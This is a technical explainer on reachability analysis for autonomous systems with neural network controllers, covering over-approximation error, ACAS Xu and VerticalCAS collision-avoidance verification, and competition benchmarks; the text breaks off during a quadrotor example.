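# Reachability analysis for autonomous systems with learned components: why it must scale, tolerate uncertainty and run often

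## What reachability analysis is, and what learned components demand of it

Reachability analysis computes every state that a system can reach from a given set of starting states. Engineers use it mainly to prove safety. If none of the reachable states is dangerous, the system is safe, at least as far as its equations describe it. The method descends from model checking, a technique developed in the early 1980s to prove properties of circuits and programs by exploring all their states. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) describes how researchers extended it in the 1990s to systems whose states change continuously. The first tools that could handle nontrivial continuous motion appeared in the early 2000s. Neural networks have since entered the control and perception of cars, aircraft and robots, and a safety proof for such a machine has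 to cover them too.

### Plant, controller and closed loop

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance behind the car ahead, has all the parts that such a proof deals with. *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) uses it as the opening example. The moving cars are the plant, the physical system under control. The controller is the software that reads the gap and the relative speed and adjusts the following car's speed. Sensors carry measurements from the plant to the controller, and actuators carry commands back. Each command changes the next measurement, so the plant and controller form a closed loop. The state of the system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, and its dimension is the length of that list. For two cars on a straight road, a position and a speed for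 each are enough, so the state has dimension four.

In the conventional version of the cruise control, the controller predicts the motion of both cars over a short period at each time step and chooses its command from that prediction. The learned version uses a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning, which means trial and reward in a simulated environment. Yusuf and Gaaloul compared eight industrial systems, each built both ways. The learned versions had on average 25.7% more core functional blocks in their design diagrams and 20.5% more connections. Larger diagrams do not by themselves make a proof harder. A more serious difficulty is that a network's behaviour depends on thousands of trained weights, whereas a conventional control law is a formula whose structure an analyst can exploit.

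### Reachable sets and what they prove

Let x stand for the state, u for the controller's command and w for the disturbance, meaning influences such as wind, friction or errors in the model. The equation of motion

dx/dt = f(x, u, w)

gives the rate at which each state variable changes. If a neural network N computes the command from the state, then u = N(x), and the closed loop obeys dx/dt = f(x, N(x), w). This is the setting of Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*. They assume that the starting state lies somewhere in an initial set X₀, which can also express doubt about where the machine is now. The disturbance may vary in any way as long as it stays inside a set W; engineers call this a bounded disturbance. The reachable set at time t is then

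R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) in X₀, and w(s) in W for every s from 0 to t },

with one end point for each combination of starting state and disturbance history. The union of these sets from time 0 to a final time T, the horizon, holds every state the system can pass through. To prove safety, one shows that R(t) has no point in common with the unsafe set at any time up to T. To prove arrival at a goal, one shows that R(T) lies wholly inside the goal set.

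Reachability analysis can also run backwards in time, to find the states that lead into a given target set. If the controller can still choose its commands, the answer depends on the order in which the definition introduces control and disturbance. For a goal, the useful set contains the states from which some control reaches the goal under every disturbance. For a danger, it contains the states from which some disturbance brings the danger about whatever the controller does. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) documents that published definitions differ in this order. This matters in practice because "for every disturbance there is a suitable control" lets the controller respond to a gust that it may be unable to foresee. With a trained network as the controller, the state determines the command, and only the disturbance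 remains free.

Industry mostly relies on simulation and testing, which reveal many faults but cover only some of the possible starting states and disturbances. Chen and Sankaranarayanan, in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an example with three state variables and four modes, each with its own equations. Of 5,000 runs from random starting states, only 6 entered one of the modes. At that rate, a set of 500 runs would miss the mode more often than not. In a more realistic system, nearly 100 million random simulations exposed no safety violation, although a more exhaustive search easily found one. Falsification uses an optimiser to steer simulations towards failure. It does better than random sampling and has had more success in industry than proof methods, but it cannot prove that no failure exists.

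The reachable set of most systems of interest cannot be computed exactly, in many cases even in principle. Whether a nonlinear system can reach a given state is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case in finitely many steps. Asarin, Maler and Pnueli proved that the question is undecidable even for systems with three or more state variables that move at a constant velocity within each region of space and change velocity only at the borders. For linear systems over a finite time horizon, the question is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true.

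Analysts therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the reachable set. If this larger set contains no unsafe states, the system is proved safe. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach them. Chen and Sankaranarayanan show both outcomes for an automatic insulin pump, computing a patient's possible blood glucose levels over 24 hours. With one setting of the control algorithm, the levels provably stay below 260 mg/dl. With another, the analysis could not establish that limit, though the patient might never exceed it. A method is sound if the set it computes is guaranteed to contain every state the model can reach. An over-approximation is conservative if it is much larger than the true set, and a very conservative one is of little use even when the method is sound.

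### How computed sets outgrow the true ones

Most methods in this field use set propagation. They divide the time horizon into short steps and start from a set that contains all initial states. For each step, they compute a set that contains every state the system can reach by the end of it, and use that set as the start of the next step. Any excess, meaning states in the set that the system can't actually reach, therefore carries over into the next step. Two sources of excess cause much of the difficulty.

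One of them is the wrapping effect. The simplest shape for a computer to handle is a box, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. Reachable sets are seldom boxes, so the tool draws a new box around the result at each step. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) works through a classical example by Ramon Moore, a founder of interval analysis. The equations dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x can describe the position and velocity of a weight on a frictionless spring. Every state circles the origin at the same rate, so a square of starting states rotates and keeps its size.

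Now suppose each step rotates the square by 45 degrees, and the square has sides of 0.1. After one step it stands on a corner, so its width is its diagonal, 0.1 × √2. The smallest upright box around it has the same width. The next step starts from this larger box, as if every point in it were reachable, and the width grows by a factor of √2 again.

| Rotations by 45° | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
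| Side of the true square | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Width of the computed box | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

After eight steps the true square is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area. Friction in the spring would not necessarily stop the box from growing. If the true set shrank by a tenth at each step, the box would still grow by a factor of 0.9 × √2, or about 1.27. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) gives the general rule for linear systems that evolve in steps, x⁺ = Ax, where x⁺ is the next state and A is a matrix. The long-run growth of the true set depends on the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, while the growth of the boxes depends on the spectral radius of |A|, which is A with all minus signs removed. The rotation matrix has spectral radius 1, and removing its minus sign increases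 this to √2.

The remedy is to track the set's orientation. Zhang and Yap covered the rotating square with many small boxes that together overshoot it by at most 0.02. When they re-boxed at every step, they needed more boxes over time to keep this accuracy. When they carried a rotating frame along with the set, a technique that goes back to Rudolf Lohner, 85 boxes were enough at each of the nine times they checked. Shapes such as zonotopes, which can lean and stretch along several directions, serve a similar purpose.

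Excess also comes from losing the dependency between variables, which matters more once a controller is in the loop. For example, suppose a plant has a single state variable that follows x⁺ = x + u, the controller commands u = −0.5x, and x lies in [−1, 1]. Substitution gives x⁺ = 0.5x, so the true next set is [−0.5, 0.5]. If one tool bounds the controller and another the plant, the command lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and adding the intervals for x and u gives [−1.5, 1.5], three times as wide as the true set. Reaching 1.5 would require x = 1 and u = 0.5 together, but at x = 1 the controller commands −0.5. Over ten steps the true set shrinks to about ±0.001 while the computed set grows to about ±58, so a controller that stabilizes the plant appears to destabilize it.

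*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) traces the problem to repeated variables in a calculation. Common bounding methods treat each occurrence as a separate unknown, so the bounds depend on how a formula is written. For x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1], the expression (x₁ + x₂)² gives the exact bounds [0, 4], while the expanded form x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² gives the looser bounds [−2, 4]. In a closed loop, the repeated variable is the state, which enters the plant's equation both directly and through the network. Jafarpour and colleagues say that bounding the network's output on its own in effect treats the controller as an adversary, because the analysis allows for the worst command in the range at every state, including commands that the network would never give there.

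Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, compared two analyses of a standard test problem with four state variables, a cart whose motion is controlled by a rotating weight. A network with 300 neurons reads the state once per time unit, and its command stays constant until the next reading. Both analyses used the same plant, network and initial set, a tiny box with sides of 0.01. The first joined an existing tool for the plant to an existing tool that bounds the network's output, and its error grew beyond tolerance after 2 control steps. The second replaced the network at each step with a Taylor model, a polynomial in the state plus a rigorous error margin, which keeps the link between state and command. It ran past 20 control steps with tight results.

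### What learning adds

The two effects above complicate any analysis of a nonlinear system. Learned components add further difficulties, most of which *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) described early on. The paper starts from the three inputs that formal verification needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a precise property to prove. Learning makes each of them harder to supply.

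The model of the system now includes a neural network, whose weights are available but offer little structure that a proof could use. In *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020) argue that traditional tools fail because networks are large, nonlinear and seldom understandable to people. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within given linear limits leads to an output within given linear limits. Their result holds for networks built from ReLUs, neurons that pass a positive value on unchanged and replace a negative one by zero. Every known exact algorithm for an NP-complete problem takes exponentially long in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange also repaired gaps in an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues.

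The argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ways the ReLUs can behave. If the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the whole network is linear and a standard method answers the question quickly. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible sign patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. The problem stays NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and a good solver can rule out most patterns for many actual networks. Sound over-approximations avoid the search but give looser bounds. The theorem covers only one pass through one network, whereas a closed loop calls the network again at every control step.

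Perception creates a different kind of problem, because a controller that steers by camera receives an image instead of the state x. The image depends on the state but also on the light, the weather and whatever else is in view. The equation u = N(x) becomes u = N(image), and nobody has an equation that yields all the images a camera might deliver at a given position. Chen and Sankaranarayanan list this link between state and camera or lidar input among the persistent challenges of the field. The perception network itself also has no specification. Seshia and colleagues ask how to state mathematically that a module distinguishes humans from other objects. They advise leaving the component unspecified and stating the requirement for the whole vehicle, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object. This suits reachability analysis, whose unsafe sets consist of states of the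 plant, but a proof about the vehicle still needs some bound on how wrong the perception can be. Other requirements are hard to formulate even for the whole system. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), safety requirements seldom arrive as complete formal specifications and are scattered across regulations, safety cases, incident reports and people's unspoken expectations.

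Classical verification could describe the environment with a model that permits more than can really happen. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list the relevant variables, and they expect a model that permits everything to raise so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. The disturbance set W in the equation above must be large enough to include the disturbances that really occur, yet small enough that a proof is still possible. Engineers therefore estimate its limits from data, such as recordings of human drivers, and the estimate depends on the quality of the recordings. Althoff and colleagues describe a test called reachset conformance, which checks whether the model's reachable sets contain all recorded behaviour of the real system. The test does not cover behaviour that nobody recorded. Statistical techniques such as conformal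 prediction replace the certain limit with one that holds with a stated probability.

Finally, a proof about a learned controller holds for only one set of weights, so it does not cover the controller after retraining. Seshia and colleagues conclude that verification must either anticipate how the learner will change or happen incrementally while the system runs. Ten years later, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the 2026 report of a workshop with 30 participants, still calls the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved. It again names unpredictable physical environments and black-box components as problems, and observes that learned methods typically scale better than rule-based ones but are harder to verify.

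### Three demands

Samuel Coogan, a control engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave a plenary lecture in May 2021 titled *Formal Assurances for Autonomous Systems from Fast Reachability*. According to Coogan (2021), learning-enabled systems and safe autonomy require reachability methods that "scale well with system size, accommodate uncertainties, and can be computed efficiently", with efficiency needed so that the computation can run frequently or inside the control loop. Coogan's abstract does not argue for each requirement separately, but the difficulties above explain them. Scale matters because networks are large and each additional vehicle or robot in a scene adds state variables. Uncertainty comes from perception and from environments known only from data. Computation must be repeated because each retraining calls for a new proof and because some limits become known only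 during operation. For example, a car can measure the traffic around it and compute reachable sets for the next few seconds, whereas no proof at the factory could have covered every street.

Each demand has methods that meet it well, but these methods tend to do worse on one of the other demands or give looser bounds on the reachable set.

Scale alone is achievable if the equations are linear. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that set propagation has handled linear systems with more than a billion state variables, but nonlinear systems with only tens. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that verified a model with 578 variables in under 3 seconds by taking large time steps wherever the safety property allows. Two established tools with fixed steps took 47 and 267 times as long. These results don't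 carry over directly to a control loop with a neural network, because the network makes the loop nonlinear even if the plant is linear.

Hamilton–Jacobi methods treat control and disturbance as players in a game, and they handle general nonlinear motion and worst-case disturbances. But they usually solve the Hamilton–Jacobi equation on a grid that spans the state space. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with four variables needs 100 million points, and one with twelve needs 10²⁴.

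Cutting the initial set into pieces and analysing each separately gives a tighter result. In the example with u = −0.5x, cutting the interval [−1, 1] into ten equal pieces and bounding x and u separately on each gives a combined next set of [−0.6, 0.6], close to the true [−0.5, 0.5] and far tighter than the [−1.5, 1.5] obtained without splitting. With one state variable this takes ten small calculations, but ten pieces per variable make 10,000 pieces for four variables and a trillion for twelve. Zhang and Yap prove a bound of this form for their own algorithm: the number of boxes it processes is at most proportional to (1/ε)ⁿ, where ε is the permitted overshoot and n the dimension. Halving the overshoot can thus multiply the work by 4 in two dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve. For a two-dimensional example whose true reachable set is a curved arc, their algorithm needed 213 boxes for an overshoot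 of 0.3, 2,389 for 0.1 and 46,421 for 0.02.

Tracking dependencies, as Dutta and colleagues did with polynomials, also gives tighter bounds but is slower. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* describes the range of choices for the network. Passing plain upper and lower limits from layer to layer is efficient, passing linear functions of the input preserves some of the dependency, and polynomials are tighter still but take more computation. Jafarpour and colleagues judge that methods which preserve the link between network and plant generally do not scale to large systems, and that most existing frameworks are either narrow in scope or too slow to use at runtime. Coogan's proposal in the lecture, mixed monotone embedding, obtains boxes around the reachable sets from a single simulated run of a system with twice as many state variables. This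 meets the demands for scale and speed, but the boxes also include states the system cannot reach.

Uncertainty makes the other problems worse. If the small example also has a disturbance w of magnitude at most 0.1 per step, so that x⁺ = 0.5x + w, the true set settles at [−0.2, 0.2] because the controller removes half of the accumulated error at each step. An analysis that has lost the dependency instead multiplies the width by 1.5 and adds the disturbance at each step, so its set grows without limit, even from the single point x = 0. How much uncertainty a method can handle therefore depends on how tight its sets are.

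Repeated computation has the strictest time limit, because a car that checks its plan ten times a second has at most a tenth of a second for each check. But each check is also somewhat easier than an analysis at the factory, which must start from every state the car might ever be in and run over a long horizon. A check on the road starts from a small set around the latest measurement and looks only a few seconds ahead, so the set needs less splitting and the excess has less time to build up. A proof that covers only the next three seconds guarantees nothing after that, so the car also needs a simple, trusted fallback controller that can, for example, brake it to a standstill from wherever the verified stretch ends.

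## Aircraft collision avoidance: why checking the network alone is not enough

Large commercial aircraft carry a system that detects other aircraft on a collision course and advises the pilot how to avoid them. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems, and its version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises turns to the left or right. The core of ACAS Xu is a very large table, and researchers have proposed replacing it with small neural networks. These networks became one of the most popular test cases in neural network verification, but a correct proof about a network can still fail to establish that two aircraft will stay apart.

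### A table compressed into 45 networks

The designers of ACAS X model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to the next state with a known probability and earns a reward or a penalty. The penalties discourage near-collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then calculates a score for every advisory in each state on a grid of possible states. For ACAS Xu, the resulting table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for the certified hardware on board an aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an array of 45 networks that approximates the table in less than 3 megabytes.

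Seven quantities describe the encounter: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The last two determine which network is used, with one network for each of the 45 combinations of nine time values and five advisories. That network takes the other five quantities as input and computes a score for each possible advisory: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total.

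Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks with continuous inputs.

### What Reluplex proved

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' program, proves a property by searching for an input that violates it. If the search covers every possibility and finds no such input, the property holds. The ReLUs make this search difficult. Each can be active or inactive, depending on the sign of its input, so a solver that tried both cases for all 300 would face 2³⁰⁰ patterns.

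Reluplex postpones this choice. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, and treats the values before and after each ReLU as two separate variables. These values may temporarily be inconsistent with the ReLU function, and Reluplex repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after it has repaired the same ReLU five times. Each split also narrows the limits on other neurons. A neuron whose input must lie between 2 and 5, for example, is always active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs settled all the others.

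One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applies, in a total of 7.8 hours, with about 52,000 splits. It ran out of time on another property, and for a third it found an input on which the network's advice differed from the table's. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed and monitors the rounding error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

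The head-on property implies very little about safety. It covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second, so the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft about 20 feet sideways. The system should prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If the aircraft in this encounter are at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision is unavoidable, even though the network gives the advice that the property requires. Another proved property covers an intruder at the same altitude and 250 to 400 feet away, which is already a near mid-air collision.

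Safety depends on what the system advised 30 seconds earlier and on how the aircraft moved in response. Each advisory changes the next input, and the system issues a new one every second. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) therefore distinguish open-loop properties, which concern a single run of the network, from closed-loop safety.

### Forward, one second at a time

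Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) gave an early closed-loop proof in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*. They used VerticalCAS, a simplified system they based loosely on an early ACAS X prototype, which advises climbs and descents. Its state consists of the intruder's height relative to the aircraft, the aircraft's climb rate, a countdown to the loss of horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. It has nine advisories, from "clear of conflict" to "strengthen climb to at least 2,500 feet per minute", and nine networks, one for each previous advisory.

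The method divides the state space into small boxes called cells. For each cell, a network verification tool determines which advisories the network could issue there. The analysis then assumes that the network could issue any of them at any point in the cell. It uses the equations of motion to compute the region where the aircraft could be one second later, and marks every cell that this region touches. Repeating this step for all marked cells gives an over-approximation of the reachable set at each second. If no marked cell lies in the near-collision zone when the countdown reaches zero, the aircraft stay apart.

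This treats the network and the plant separately, which in the previous section made a stabilizing controller look unstable. Small cells limit the resulting error, because the network can issue only one or a few advisories within each. They are practical here because only height and climb rate need a fine division. Even so, the analysis used 3.65 million cells and 32.8 million queries to Reluplex, which took 175 CPU-hours. It proved that no near-collision occurs with an intruder in level flight if the pilot's response stays within stated limits.

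Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, repeated the analysis later that year with slightly larger networks and a faster tool, ReluVal. The 52.5 million queries now took 5.5 CPU-hours. They also continued the analysis past the end of the countdown, because two aircraft on the same course could stay one above the other indefinitely. The set of marked cells stopped changing 29 seconds after the countdown ended. Further steps would reproduce the same set, so the proof holds for all later times.

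Analysing horizontal turns took more computation. The cells for HorizontalCAS, a companion system that advises turns, span three continuous variables, two for the intruder's position and one for its heading. The analysis required 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 CPU-hours, even with speeds fixed at 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. It guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet when both aircraft behaved exactly as modelled. When Julian and Kochenderfer gave the intruder the same speed as the aircraft, they could not verify safety, because the over-approximation in the computed sets let the intruder gradually get closer in the analysis than it really could.

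### Backward from the collision

Bak and Tran analyzed the 45 networks of ACAS Xu itself, over the full range of speeds. They changed two things. First, they round the state to a grid before passing it to the network, a step they call quantization. The network then receives only a finite number of different inputs, so they can find its advisories by running it on each one. This works for a network of any size or type and avoids the search over ReLUs. Second, they work backwards from near-collisions, because these states fill a much smaller region than all possible starting states.

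The procedure divides the near-collision states into pieces by position, speed and heading. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, and with all previous advisories and both kinds of vertical motion, there are 1,267,200 pieces. For each piece the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the set of states one second earlier from which the given turn leads into the piece. The motion during one turn command is linear in the chosen variables, so this set is exact.
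2. It runs the networks on every grid point that the set touches and keeps only the parts where they really command that turn.
3. It repeats both steps from what remains. If nothing remains, no encounter can end in this piece. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the limit of the system's range, the algorithm has found a complete path from a permitted start to a near-collision.

Such a path comes from the system with rounding, so Bak and Tran replay it on the original networks. If it is harmless there, they refine the grid and try again.

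The analysis makes assumptions that favour the system: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once. It also checks for collisions only once per second. Even so, on a server with 128 virtual processors, it usually took less than a minute to find a near-collision that also occurred with the original networks. In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range but could not get out of its way in time. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. A system can cause some collisions even if it reduces the number on average.

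A third case suggests a fault in how the network receives the angle to the intruder. A few seconds before the near-collision, the advice changed from weak left to strong right just as this angle passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

Random simulation also found failures, but only the more obvious ones. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude, and each batch contained about 17 near-collisions on average. When one aircraft was climbing or descending relative to the other, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. In all the same-altitude failures that simulation found, the aircraft flew slower than 453 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882.

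The method can also prove safety. When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved that no near-collision was possible, using 3.7 million checks that took 32 minutes. The proof covers only the system with rounding, so the original networks could still fail between grid points. An operator could close this gap by installing the rounding step in the aircraft, though the advice would be slightly worse. The networks would then behave like a large table again, without needing the memory to store one.

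For the fixed speeds of HorizontalCAS, the backward method finished in 61 seconds, or at most about 2 CPU-hours on that server, compared with 227 CPU-hours for the forward analysis. The networks it analysed were larger. However, the forward proof covers the original networks without rounding, so the two results are not equivalent.

### The pilot as a disturbance

Bak and Tran assume that the aircraft follows each advisory exactly. In a system such as VerticalCAS, the pilot decides how hard to pull on the controls, so the analysis has to allow for different responses to the same advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer treat the response as a bounded disturbance, with each advisory limiting the acceleration to a range.

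In their first study, the pilot answered an ordinary climb advisory with an upward acceleration between g/4 and g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 32.2 feet per second squared. They could prove safety for this range, but not when the pilot could accelerate at up to g/2. In the second study, they widened the range step by step around a central value. With no deviation, the aircraft were at least 390 feet apart vertically at the end of the countdown. With a deviation of 5 feet per second squared either way, the guaranteed distance fell to 101 feet, just above the limit. The proof failed at 6 feet per second squared, which leaves open whether the real system would also fail.

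The proof covers narrower ranges of responses than those used to design the system. A Markov decision process lets designers assign a low probability to an extreme response and weigh it against the drawbacks of extra alerts. A reachability proof has to hold for every response within its limits, however unlikely, so those limits must exclude responses that the designers considered possible.

Delay was more damaging than weak acceleration. With a delay of up to three seconds, the pilot may be following any advisory from the last three seconds, and near-collisions became reachable. For example, the intruder may be slightly above when the system advises a descent. The pilot, still following an older advisory, climbs past the intruder, so the system now advises a climb. The pilot then begins the descent advised earlier, and the cycle repeats. This fault lies outside the networks, and Julian and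 Kochenderfer also fixed it there, by adding a rule that prevents the system from reversing its advice more than once. With this rule, the proof succeeded.

Sensor error remained an unsolved problem. Allowing the measured position in HorizontalCAS to be wrong by 5% of the distance made the network analysis about a hundred times slower, and the analysis could not show that the system was safe. In many cells the network might now advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the analysis could not rule out endless reversals between the two.

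### One encounter, two pilots

VerticalCAS is also a benchmark in ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) contains the latest results. The benchmark uses nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, the two will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds, and the previous advisory is "clear of conflict". The aircraft is descending towards the intruder's altitude at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The tools must show that the vertical distance stays above 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds.

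For an ordinary climb advisory, the pilot may choose an upward acceleration of g/4, 7g/24 or g/3. Some tools cannot follow all the choices efficiently, so the rules allow them to fix one strategy, either always the middle value or always the value that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | verified | verified |
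| −22.5 | verified | falsified |
| −25.5 | falsified | falsified |
| −28.5 | falsified | falsified |

CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed both strategies, while JuliaReach analysed only the middle one. The tools gave consistent verdicts, and none took longer than 0.4 seconds. The problem is small, with one climb rate at a time, a height range of four feet and only ten steps.

The change at −22.5 is easy to follow by hand. Let d be the aircraft's height above the intruder, v its climb rate and a the pilot's acceleration. After one second the height is d + v + a/2 and the climb rate is v + a. Assume the aircraft starts at 129 feet, the least favourable height, and the network issues an ordinary climb or "do not descend" advisory from the first second.

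| Seconds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height with a = 7g/24 (feet) | 129.0 | 111.2 | 102.8 | 103.8 |
| Height with a = g/4 (feet) | 129.0 | 110.5 | 100.1 | 97.7 |

The middle response stops the descent with less than 3 feet to spare. The weaker response differs by only 1.3 feet per second squared, yet it takes the aircraft below 100 feet in the third second. The same calculation for the other three climb rates matches the competition's verdicts.

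The benchmark requires vertical distance from the first second, when the loss of horizontal separation is still 24 seconds away, and its ten steps end 15 seconds before that moment, so "falsified" does not mean that the aircraft nearly collide. "Verified" covers only the two pilot strategies that the tools checked, although three choices at each of ten steps allow up to 59,049 different sequences. The choice that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder now may not be the worst in the long run, because it may also lead the network to issue a stronger advisory in the next second. The original question, which asks about all possible choices, still has a definite answer for −22.5, because one failing sequence is enough to refute safety.

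### Proofs without a time limit

Proving safety for ten seconds, or even for one whole encounter, means following the aircraft step by step. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) avoid this in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. An expert first proves that a control envelope is safe, using differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proofs about systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. The envelope is a rule that states which actions are allowed in each state, without choosing between them.

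For adaptive cruise control, such an envelope always allows full braking and allows other accelerations only if the gap and the relative speed satisfy certain formulas. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, rules out a collision and remains true after every control cycle as long as the controller chooses an allowed action. The proof therefore covers any number of cycles. The remaining step is to check that the network chooses an allowed action in every state that satisfies the invariant.

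This last check again tests an input-output property of the network alone, like those proved with Reluplex. Katz and colleagues tested rules that seemed sensible for a collision avoidance system, whereas the envelope comes from a proof about how the aircraft or car moves. Checking the network alone is enough if somebody has already proved that the property implies safety.

That prior proof is the main requirement. For aircraft, Teuber and colleagues could use an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved for ACAS X. The resulting property contains nonlinear terms and up to 112 distinct conditions, which ordinary network verification tools do not accept. The new tool divides it into simpler linear queries and then checks any apparent violation exactly. The tool needed about 19,000 queries, whereas simply expanding the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion.

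Teuber and colleagues applied it to networks for vertical advisories with 270 ReLUs each, more than twice as many as in Julian and Kochenderfer's second study. They proved that the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, which took 21 and 17 minutes respectively. The other six networks they analysed were unsafe. Finding the first counterexample took between 2 and 83 minutes, and mapping all the unsafe regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. In one example, the network reversed a previous advisory to climb, advising a strong descent instead, and a near-collision followed six seconds later.

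These verdicts are consistent with Julian and Kochenderfer's proof, which concerned different networks and covered only encounters that begin at the edge of the system's range. The envelope method checks every state in the invariant, including some that the network might never steer the aircraft into, so it is the stricter test. It also covers an intruder that the sensors detect late. The two positive results assume an intruder in level flight and leave out "clear of conflict" advisories. For climbing or descending intruders, a partial search found counterexamples for these two networks as well. An encounter can also pass from a safe network to an unsafe one, since each new advisory selects the network for the next second.

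### Proofs as evidence for certification

An aircraft manufacturer needs a regulator's approval as well as a successful verification result. Baheri, Ren and colleagues argued in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (2022) that learned components did not fit the certification guidelines of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which relied on extensive testing. They named three obstacles: the need for comprehensive requirements, a scarcity of feasible verification methods, and designs that nobody can inspect in the usual way because their behaviour comes from training data more than from program code.

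Collision avoidance is a comparatively easy case. The requirement is a distance in feet, and the networks do not change during flight, so their objection that learning systems may modify themselves in operation does not apply. The proofs described above provide some of the missing verification methods. But each proof depends on assumed limits on how the pilot, the intruder and the sensors behave, and only measurements can show that real pilots respond within three seconds or that position errors stay below 5%.

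Baheri and colleagues propose adding an onboard monitor because they do not expect analysis before flight to catch every unsafe action. Full reachability analysis is too slow to run during flight, so engineers would compute tables in advance. For each range of speeds and accelerations, the tables would bound how far the aircraft can move, typically over the next 5 to 20 seconds. The monitor would look up the bound for the current speed and acceleration, add it to the measured position, and switch to a fallback controller if the predicted region violated a safety rule.

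## A drone with twelve states: what current tools can prove

The time a full reachability analysis takes depends heavily on the number of state variables. VerticalCAS describes an encounter with three numbers and the previous advisory. A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, needs twelve numbers, three each for position, velocity, orientation (roll, pitch and yaw) and rotation rates. A quadrotor is one of the twelve benchmarks in the 2026 ARCH competition, whose results Sasaki and colleagues report, and none of the others has more state variables.

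A neural network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons receives the drone's state every 0.1 seconds. It sets the thrust and two torques, which stay constant until the next update. At the start, each coordinate of position and velocity may lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, while the angles and rotation rates are zero. The drone must climb into the altitude band from 0.94 to 1.06 and stay there. The analysis covers 5 seconds, or 50 control periods. The model contains no wind, and the network receives the exact state.

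For each control period, a tool bounds the commands the network can output for the current set of states, then encloses the resulting motion.

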